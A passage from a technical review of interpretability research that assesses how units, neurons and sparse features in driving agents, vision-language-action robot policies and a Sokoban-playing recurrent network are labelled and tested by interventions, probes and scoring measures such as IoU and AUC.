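In all the keyboard experiments, a person decides when to brake or turn, so the success rates reflect how a person performs with a usable set of controls. The improvement in the forest depends on that person being able to see the trees. The experiments support the labels because forcing a unit produced the named movement well enough for a person to steer with it.

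Even that evidence lacks an important control, because neither the main experiments nor the appendix has people steer with randomly chosen units or with units whose rhythm matches poorly. The PPO driving network has 512 hidden units, and many of them might turn or slow the car if forced hard enough. A person could learn to use such a unit whatever its rhythm. Bau and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation in their work on flawed GAN pictures by also ablating random units.

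A more direct test would follow the neuroscience experiments, in which a researcher stimulates a site and sees what moves, without first choosing the site by its rhythm. In a simulator, researchers could force each of the 512 units in turn and check whether the best-matching unit for speed is also among those that change speed most. This would also test Policy Dissection's assumption that each quantity has one main unit. The matching step cannot test that assumption, because some unit always has the lowest discrepancy.

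There is also a tension between the formula for the sign and the way the method is supposed to work. Li and colleagues describe forcing a unit as setting the rate at which a quantity changes, as an accelerator does. Suppose a unit does exactly this during normal driving, with activity sin(ωt):

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k \sin(\omega t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = -\frac{k}{\omega}\cos(\omega t) + \text{constant}$$

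The speed then lags a quarter of a cycle behind the unit, so |p| = π/2, ρ = 0 and v = 0. The formula therefore gives no usable value for a perfect accelerator. It works best for a unit that rises and falls with speed itself, as a speedometer does.

When Li and colleagues forced the speed unit to a negative value, the car braked. If the unit were a speedometer whose reading the network compared with a target speed, a falsely low reading should have made the car accelerate, so the unit evidently wasn't a speedometer of that kind. The matching rhythm made the unit a candidate, but the support for the label comes from the intervention.

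Li and colleagues also offer evidence from training. As the driving agent improved, the discrepancy between the speed unit and the car's speed fell, and the agent's performance and the discrepancy both changed fastest between epochs 20 and 30. This evidence is less persuasive because they chose the unit for its low discrepancy at the end of training, and a unit chosen that way will usually have had a higher discrepancy earlier.

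### Neurons named by the words they favour

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training, which starts with a model that already handles images and text and adjusts it to imitate expert robot movements. Most of this work has been done on OpenVLA and the π0 models, which learned this way. Their units may therefore have meanings that come from text and have nothing to do with robots.

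Häon and colleagues used this to label neurons without recording any movement. The feed-forward part of each layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where f_i(x) is the activity of neuron i, and w_i is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activity. The model turns lists of this form into probabilities for its output tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. The researchers can therefore work out which words w_i makes more likely. One neuron favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys", for example. A label of this kind describes what the neuron adds to the calculation, whereas dissection describes when a unit is active.

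The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer in π0 and in the model it was built from. They used a lenient standard, calling a neuron interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Both models had similar shares of interpretable neurons, so robot training largely preserved the neurons' meanings, even though the finished policy outputs only actions.

Häon and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect movement by forcing groups of 10 or 20 of them to a fixed value in OpenVLA. They used ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Groups chosen for "fast" words moved the robot's hand 27.73% farther on average than groups chosen for "slow" words. The difference varied a lot between settings, with a maximum of 148.54%. The standardised effects ranged from 1.419 down to −0.091, which is slightly in the wrong direction.

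They also tested a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST. They first fine-tuned the model on 75 demonstrations of lifting a toy penguin into a basket at various heights and 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. With the "low" neurons forced on, the arm carried the penguin lower than in any other condition, and forcing on the "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Forcing random neurons, a control that Policy Dissection lacks, also had little effect. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than forcing the neurons.

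The robot arm carried out the altered movements in the height test but not in the speed test. In the speed test, it always made the movement that the unaltered model chose, while the researchers calculated what each altered version would have done from the same position. This isolates the neurons' direct effect on the next action, but it doesn't show whether a slowed arm would still finish the task. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

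### Features matched to events

A neuron's top words are little help in identifying a grasp or a release. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) therefore compared sparse features with what the robot does. They let OpenVLA and π0.5 attempt each of 40 LIBERO tasks 50 times and recorded the path of the robot's hand. A program then reduced each path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, reproduce it within a set tolerance. Each attempt had about four to seven such points, often where the robot grasped or released something.

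The researchers grouped similar moments within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the attempt, and kept the groups that occurred in at least half of the attempts. They then scored every sparse feature by how its activity changed around these moments. A feature scored well if it briefly peaked, switched on or switched off at the right moment, regardless of its average activity.

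To test whether the scores identify features the robot depends on, the researchers set one feature at a time to zero and ran the tasks again. The table gives success rates averaged over the top few features of each ranking. π0.5 has two parts, a backbone that processes images and instructions and an action expert that produces the movements. Its ranges in the table cover four layers of each part.

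| Part of the policy | No change | Features that best match events | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, how well a feature matches events predicts its importance much better than its average activity does. Event matching adds nothing in π0.5, where removing a single feature from the backbone hardly ever matters and removing any highly active feature from the action expert makes the robot fail. Even in OpenVLA, removing a feature that the researchers had chosen for one task lowered success on other tasks by almost as much, so the features are not specific to their events. Jin and colleagues conclude that many of these features contribute to calculations that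 different tasks share, and they don't claim to know what individual features mean.

It is hard to tell what a feature does when changing it makes the robot fail completely, so they also tried gentler changes. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it still completed all 20 attempts. Changing another feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts. That feature came from the random group, so the ranking by events had missed a feature useful for controlling height.

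Researchers suppressed features on a real Mobile ALOHA robot while its arm followed instructions to approach either red or yellow chips. Stronger suppression in layer 17 of the action expert left the hand farther from the chips of the instructed colour, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the changes small because badly chosen ones could cause large, dangerous movements. They did not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

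### Names tested on new episodes

Researchers disagree about how many sparse features in these policies have a general meaning. In an earlier study of π0.5 and OpenVLA, at most one feature in ten counted as general, and the rest were active in only a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged the activity for all image patches, words and action positions in a frame before training the autoencoder, and then named features by inspection. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a separate study of five such policies in which averaging destroyed information needed for actions, even when the autoencoder reconstructed the averages well.

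Ahmed and colleagues kept the positions separate and fixed a list of concepts beforehand. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if its precision for a concept is at least 90% and its recall is at least 5%. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name must then meet the same thresholds in new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included eight new starting positions per task and one new task.

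The recall requirement is low, so a "bowl grasped" feature can be inactive during most grasps. The precision requirement is stricter. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels to check for chance matches, no feature received a name. With the real labels, each set of ten OpenVLA tasks had 15 to 31 features whose next-action names still applied at new starting positions, and 13 to 28 with names for states.

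No neuron in OpenVLA passed the same test. This is compatible with the findings of Häon and colleagues, who labelled neurons by the words they make more likely and forced 10 or 20 of them at once. A neuron can help slow the robot and still be active on many unrelated occasions.

Ahmed and colleagues then held individual OpenVLA features at 1.5 times their highest recorded values while the robot was moving. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and the arm moved 5 to 22 cm that way within 20 steps. Shifting the model's activations by the same amount in random directions, or holding other features at the same multiple, raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. This is some of the strongest evidence for movement labels in a large robot policy, because the labels had already passed a test on new episodes and the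 controls had little effect.

The same experiment on π0.5 gave the opposite result. Forcing on the feature named "move in the +x direction" lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Probes trained to predict the same decision also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder didn't cause the reversal. When the researchers chose a feature by its calculated effect on the action, forcing it on raised the share of +x steps to 100%. That feature was labelled "−x", though its precision was too low to justify the label. The robot failed every task while the feature was forced on.

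A feature can therefore predict a movement on new episodes and still have the opposite effect on it. The false speedometer reading would produce this kind of reversal, though the cause in π0.5 is unknown. Policy Dissection has the same weakness, because it infers the sign of a unit's effect from recordings of normal behaviour.

### Features that go with failure

Named features can also help detect that a robot is about to fail. Ahmed and colleagues trained a simple classifier on whether each named feature was active, how long it had recently been active and how often it switched on and off. They measured the classifier's performance as the probability that it scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance.

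On π0.5 in simulation, the classifier scored 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used the layer's full activity. It caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, while the full-activity classifier caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. On OpenVLA, the two classifiers performed about equally well. On a real Franka arm, the main version scored 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither result is clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

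The names were also meant to explain failures. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the method reports a premature decision to close the gripper. A language model turns the record of active features into a short note. The notes mostly agreed with these records, but they gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 on the real stove task. A fixed rule applied to the same records did about as well, so the main problem was that the concepts did not separate the types of failure well enough, rather than the language model.

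A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery becomes unlikely, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restored saved moments of failed OpenVLA attempts in the simulator and let the policy continue from each one several times, with some randomness. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the policy's estimated chance of success never exceeds 10%. Before that point, a classifier using sparse features scored 0.71 at telling failures from successes. At a low alarm threshold, it warned in time for 88% of failures but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful attempts. At a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%.

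Rogers and colleagues also looked for single features that are associated with failure. Feature 480 is the most convincing example. It was most active in 30 attempts across four tasks, and 29 of them failed. In the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, the feature becomes active when the gripper reaches a pot and stays there without lifting it.

Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30, but all of those attempts came from the moka pot task, in which the robot fails 88% of the time. A feature that responded only to the task would have about 26 failures in its top 30. Thirty attempts drawn at random from that task's 50 would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time, and the researchers were choosing from 2,048 features.

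Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what happens when a feature becomes active, then tested whether another model could use the description to recognise such moments in new clips. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. The description of feature 850, one of those tied to the moka pot task, scored 0.42, worse than guessing. They regard the features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes, and they did not change any of them while the robot was running. Suppressing feature 480 during a stalled grasp would show whether it helps keep the robot stuck.

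## Labelling an agent's units by the moves it plans

A unit may first become active for a planned move 50 steps ahead, and the agent may change course before then. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far to label such units, and it labels most of the units in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

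### Sokoban and its network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The levels here are 10 by 10 squares with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains 10 for finishing.

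The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each, so 96 units in all. Each channel has one value for every square of the board and keeps its values from one move to the next. The three layers run three times before each move. Their filters cover 3 by 3 squares, so most information travels one square per layer. The network learned by trial and error over two billion steps, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

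The network's behaviour had already suggested planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, held the agent still for the first six steps of a level while the network kept running. This raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Without the wait, the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step lowers its score. The wait removed about 75% of these circles, so most of them probably serve to give the network more time to calculate.

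### Path channels

A path channel is active at a square if a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. If a "box right" channel is active at three neighbouring squares in a row, the agent will push a box right three times. A whole route appears as a chain of active squares across several channels.

A channel can count as active when its value is strongly negative, as with one of the main "box down" channels. The channels' maps are also slightly offset from the board, so the researchers tried shifts of up to two squares in each direction to find each channel's offset. As with the Heist agent, ordinary dissection would have missed some of these channels.

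Taufeeque and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, after looking at every channel.

| Label | What the channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares that a box will leave in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
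| Pooled next action | The next move, at every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in total. Some of the labels are tentative. For example, the notes on one channel read "some box-left-moves?".

As a check, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values from five facts about the current board and twelve about future moves. For box channels, the predicted and actual values had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 when they used only the current board. Adding the facts about future moves raised the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.77 for entity channels, as expected, since these mostly mark things already on the board. It raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40 for the unlabelled channels, so some of these probably carry part of the plan too.

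A program later approximated the hand labelling by giving a channel a label if the channel predicted the corresponding moves with an AUC above 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a square where the move happens gets a higher value than one where it doesn't, and it can overstate how well a channel predicts a rare move. On the original network, the program found three of the four grid next-action channels and all four pooled ones. For box and agent channels, its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 73.7%. In each of four more networks with different random starting points, it found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. The same kinds of channel therefore appear across training runs, although the exact labels depend on who or what assigns them.

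A label such as "will be pushed right" can refer to what will happen or to what the network currently plans, and these differ whenever the plan changes. In one level, the network's activity first indicated that a box would go down and then right, but the box eventually took another route. A score based on the box's actual route would count the early activity as wrong, even though it may have accurately represented the plan at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode when they trained their probes in 2024 because the plan was still forming.

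### Two boxes crossing one square

Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and later a second box will cross the same square going down. The network must store both directions and their order. It has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the channels' activity over many squares from which the agent pushed one box right and later another box down. They found that the second box's push first appears in a long-term "box down" channel. Meanwhile, a short-term "box right" channel represents the first box's push and suppresses the short-term "box down" channel at that square. Once the first box has moved on, the suppression ends, and the activity passes from the long-term "box down" channel to the short-term one.

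The time until a move is therefore part of what a path channel represents. With a dictionary that contained only "a box will leave this square downwards", both "down" channels would get the same label, which would omit the difference in timing that separates the two plans.

### Clearing the memory

To find out where the network stores its plan, the researchers cleared the memory of selected channels. At each step, they replaced the values those channels carried over with the values the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels kept any information that a single picture could provide but lost whatever had taken longer to build up.

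Clearing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of them, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. This is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the long-term plan.

The test measures how much the network relies on a channel's memory, not on the channel as a whole. The 37 other channels include the pooled next-action channels, which largely determine the agent's move. Clearing their memory does little harm, presumably because the network computes the next action afresh each time. The test also treats the path channels as a group, so it can't show whether a channel labelled "right" should have been labelled "left".

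### Forcing a different move

To test the directions, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments of play, trying to change the agent's next move. The table compares the results with those for the 2024 probes, which they had trained on the same network.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
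| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from the box probe | 82.5% |
| Direction from the agent probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect score for the pooled channels is the least surprising, because the last part of the network computes the move directly from them. The box channels are a harder test, because the network first copies their plan into the agent channels, shifted by one square since the agent has to stand behind the box, and then extracts the next move.

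The agent channels score low because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also tested them when it was. If the agent were pushing a box 40% of the time, for example, a score of 53.2% would mean that the edit worked in 89% of the remaining cases. Repeating the test only on moments without a push would evaluate the label more fairly.

The channels' advantage over the probes is clear for the agent but not for boxes, where the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 and 82.5 ± 2.5). The probe scores are also more generous than they look, because an edit counted as a success if any of the alternative directions worked. The researchers had a reason for this rule: the network resists pushes that would obviously trap a box, so some directions are not a fair test. On average, a single attempt with the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time, and one with the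 agent probe 7.1%. Three independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 0.87 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.071)^3 \approx 0.20$$

These figures are close to the published 82.5% and 20.7%. The channel scores also count any alternative move as a success, so a single edit to a channel would presumably succeed less often than the table suggests.

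All these scores concern the agent's next move. They show that the channels control what the agent does now, but supporting a label about a move 30 steps away requires a test in which that later move changes.

### Reading the weights as rules

Each pair of connected channels has a kernel, a 3-by-3 grid of weights that determines how activity in one channel affects the other at the same square and its neighbours. Labelling the channels helps us interpret these weights. For example, if both channels stand for "a box will go right", a large weight one square to the right is easy to interpret, because a box that moves right from one square arrives at the next and may keep going right.

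Let R and D be the activity of the "box right" and "box down" channels, with x counting squares to the right and y counting squares down. Without the network's gates and the other two directions, the rules for R are roughly

$$R'(x,y) \approx R(x,y) + a\,[R(x{-}1,y) + R(x{+}1,y)] + b\,[D(x,y{-}1) + D(x{+}1,y)] - c\,D(x,y) - w\,S(x,y)$$

The terms with a extend a path in a straight line, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The terms with b add a turn. Because a is larger than b, a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. S marks walls, targets and other places where a path has to stop. The term with c makes the stronger direction at a square suppress the weaker one. This happens only in short-term channels, so plans for later moves stay intact.

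Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition on a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes were present in the channels at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes remained.

The same kernels also prune dead ends. When a path runs into a wall, the activity there becomes negative, and the extension kernels carry the negative values back along the path until another branch can take over. In 512 levels, the researchers found moments when this was about to happen and made the negative value positive. The neighbouring part of the path then survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other causes, such as competition between directions.

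The rules also explain how the network chooses between routes, which the labels alone would not show. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer route because the straight extension at its end arrived with higher activity. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore chooses the route that connects first and most strongly, which is usually the shortest because paths grow one square at a time.

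These rules describe kernels averaged over many channels. The researchers also show the individual kernels between "box down" channels, and most of these kernels don't have the ideal pattern. The averages may capture what the channels do together, but we can't assume that each connection follows the rules.

### Steering to a 40-by-40 board

The last part of the network accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the third layer, so the recurrent layers could run on boards of any size. The network then solved some much larger levels but failed on simple zig-zag corridors of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long they let it compute.

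The network failed on larger levels because activity in its path channels faded as a path grew, so the plan couldn't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the memory by 1.2, the activity travelled farther and the network could solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level with a misleading dead end. Before the change, it had solved the 20-by-20 version but not the 30-by-30 one. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on the 40-by-40 board and the activity elsewhere became chaotic.

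This is a good test of the explanation, since the fading activity suggested a specific repair and the repair worked. It is weaker evidence for separating path channels from other channels, because strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening the memory kernels of every channel.

### Plans found with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in a network of the same design, which they trained themselves on boards of 8 by 8 squares. They used linear probes rather than labelling channels. For each square, one probe predicted whether the next box to leave it would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it again. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

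Each probe read only one layer's 32 values at the square it made predictions about. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, although it helped a lot when the probes read the board instead of the network. The plan for a square is therefore mostly stored at that square. By following the predictions from one pass to the next, Bush and colleagues saw several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They concluded that the network performs something like a bidirectional search, and later analysis of the kernels showed how it could do so.

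The two accounts are largely compatible, because a probe is a weighted sum of channels and can combine several path channels that point in the same direction. But the box probe predicts only the next push from each square. If two boxes will cross a square, the probe has no output for the second push, so it could not have revealed how the network stores both pushes.

A common objection to probes is that they find information a network contains but doesn't use, and the 2024 results give this some support. A probe for which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 74.2%, but editing the network along the probe's direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in at most 15.1% of cases. The agent probe had a similar F1 score, 72.3%, and also steered behaviour poorly.

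Yet the probe of Bush and colleagues steered the agent very well. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route to the start of that route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Steering in the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size.

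Several differences could explain the gap between 98.8% and 20.7%. In the walking levels, the agent must walk a long way before it can push anything, so its own planned movements matter. Bush and colleagues also edited a whole route at every step, while the 2024 tests edited a single square and left contradictory information at the other squares. Following a slightly longer route is also a smaller change than making an arbitrary move in a hard level. Finally, the two networks were trained separately.

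Some probe directions clearly steer the agent in Sokoban, so it is too strong to say that probes find representations that are predictive and not causal. A probe's accuracy still doesn't show how well its direction will steer the agent. For a label about future moves, the test by Bush and colleagues is better than the channel edits in one respect, because success depends on a whole sequence of moves. Repeating "never" at every step may act like a wall across the short route, but the network still has to plan around it.

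AI systems are also better at reading a plan than at showing what it does. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from Bush and colleagues, but not the findings. The team recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. It did better with probes than with interventions, and it did not discover that the network plans in both directions.

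### When the network's grid matches the board

Sokoban is unusually favourable for this kind of labelling. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every square, so a channel that represents "box right" in one corner will tend to represent it elsewhere too. A fully connected layer doesn't share weights across squares, so it could use different units for the same move at each one. With 64 squares and four directions, researchers would have to look for 256 kinds of push instead of four. The layer could also spread each move over many units.

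Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a Sokoban network that isn't recurrent. It passes each board through 24 blocks of layers and has no memory, though it also keeps one position per square. Probes for box moves improved until about layer 10 and probes for agent moves until about layer 16, which suggests that the network computes the box moves before the agent moves.

But a matching grid isn't enough to produce the same labels. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts, and found little sign of the agent-movement concept from Sokoban. Probes could read a version limited to the next 16 steps, but less accurately, perhaps because the agent planned only as far as the next useful object and often changed its plan. Another recurrent convolutional network, described in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*,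 solves mazes by ruling out dead ends. Its units would need labels about dead ends rather than directions, just as the cheese channels in the mouse's network needed labels about a place.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes earlier experiments on a chess network that represents each square separately and uses attention, not convolutions, to pass information between squares. Changing the representations of squares where pieces would land in future moves had unusually large effects on the network's choice of move. Locating a planned move therefore doesn't require convolutions, though this network still has a representation for every square of the board.

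Bush and colleagues assume that each part of a plan has its own location in the network, but many networks have no such locations. They expect the assumption to fail for fully connected networks that control simulated robots, where a probe would have to read a whole layer at once. In language models, the only positions are those of the words and other symbols in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for plans at the line break, before the model writes the next line, and distinguished information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. Only Gemma-3-27B had a plan at the line break that affected what it wrote. Around layer 30, the causal influence moved from the last word of the previous line to the line break.

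## How to tell whether a label is right

Researchers labelled the church generator's units by IoU, the driving agent's units by comparing spectrograms, and some of the Sokoban channels by AUC. Different measures can favour different labels for the same unit, so a high score is informative only if we know which mistakes would have lowered it.

### One form for every score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost all published ways of scoring a label have the same form. Take a set of inputs. One vector, a, lists the unit's value on each input. Another, c, lists whether the concept is present there, or how likely it is. The score is some function M of the two:

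$$s = M(a, c)$$

The 19 reviewed studies differ in M, in the source of c (human raters, a labelled dataset or another model), and in whether each entry represents a whole picture, a pixel or a word. Separating M from the other choices lets researchers test it by itself.

The paper's example is a unit that is active for pets. The inputs are six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so a is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active. (The studies of the shape-sorting agent and the robot policies use these two names the other way round, because they treat the unit as predicting the concept.)

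| Label | c | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike recall and precision, IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels. "Animal" has the same recall as "pet", even though the unit is inactive for half of the animals. "Dog" and "cat" have the same precision as "pet", but each leaves out pictures that activate the unit.

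### Deleting labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. In the missing-labels test, they randomly deleted about half of the positive entries from the right concept for a unit, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random false positives to roughly double the number of positives, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on units from image and language models, and on simulated units that match their concepts perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version.

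Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold on c varies. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Plain accuracy failed both tests because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and agreement on these inputs makes up most of the score.

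Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Take AUC, with the unit's value as the predictor and ties counting half. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the inputs that contain its concept, a share γ of the total. If we delete half of the labels, the scores fall from 1 to

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{4 - 2\gamma}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{2}$$

For a concept present in one input in a thousand, the AUC is still 0.99975. The IoU halves however rare the concept is.

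Passing both tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also checked how well each measure ranked right labels above wrong ones for units whose concepts they already knew. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and F1 and 0.67 for recall. IoU may have done worse than correlation because it needs a threshold, which discards the differences between strong and weak activity. Most of these units were in the final layer of a classifier, so the ranking may not hold for units deeper inside a network.

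### Labels that may be too narrow or too broad

IoU, the main score in dissection, passes both tests, but it depends on the threshold and can be high by chance for a unit that is nearly always active. Human judgments based on a unit's most active pictures are weaker evidence for a label because they measure only recall. The workers who accepted 149 of 154 labels in the living-room generator would probably have accepted "furniture" for a sofa unit too.

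The airplane unit has the opposite problem. Its 85.6% accuracy weights airplanes and everything else equally, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that this type of score fails the missing-labels test. A unit that responded to anything in the sky could score about as well.

A label can also pass a test on generated pictures while being too narrow. The pictures made from the prompt "dog" count as positives, but nobody checks whether the comparison pictures contain dogs. A unit that responds to pets in general will have a high average value on pictures of dogs, so you can't tell from the average that the label "dog" leaves out cats. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating precision with generated pictures and recall with human ratings, and combining them into an F1 score.

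In Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* assigns a label automatically if the channel's value predicts it with an AUC above 0.95. This version of AUC fails the missing-labels test. Suppose pushes in each of the four directions cover 2% of squares, and a channel is active on all four kinds, or 8% of squares. In every 100 squares, the channel is active on both "box right" squares and on 6 of the other 98, so its AUC for "box right" is 1 − 0.5 × 6/98 ≈ 0.97. It would pass as a "box right" channel, though its IoU with that label is only 0.25.

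The program found 31 box channels in the original network, where the researchers had found 20 by hand. We would expect this excess if the program had accepted some channels that combine several directions. The interventions are therefore the main evidence that each channel has the right direction.

Ahmed and colleagues accepted robot features that were inactive most of the time the named concept was present, so the names can be too broad. A feature labelled "bowl grasped" may represent only one way of grasping a bowl.

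### Labels for what a unit does

The framework covers only which inputs activate a unit, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider possibly its most significant limitation. To describe what is missing, they split the network after the unit's layer:

$$f(x) = g\big(f_k(x),\, f_{\neg k}(x)\big)$$

The value of unit k on input x is f_k(x), the values of the layer's other units are f_¬k(x), and the rest of the network is g. An input label is a readable approximation of how f_k(x) depends on x. An output label approximates how g(z, f_¬k(x)) changes when someone sets unit k to z and keeps the other units' values fixed.

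A unit may need different labels for different purposes. For example, the π0.5 feature named "move in the +x direction" predicted that movement in new episodes, but forcing the feature on made the movement rarer.

Dissection uses the same measures to compare a generator unit's natural values with the concepts in the finished picture. To apply these measures to interventions, researchers could replace a with the values they set and c with the resulting change in the output. They would need to measure that change for every concept in the dictionary. A group of units that adds only doors has the same average causal effect on doors as a group that adds equally many doors and also windows, so this effect alone can't show that the label "door" is too narrow. The values researchers set should also stay within the unit's normal range.

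For an agent, researchers also have to decide which output to measure. The next action from a fixed state is the easiest, but a label about a goal or plan concerns later actions, so testing it means letting the agent continue. In some starting states, rival labels must predict different behaviour, as in the maze where the route to cheese on the right begins with a left turn.

### Controls

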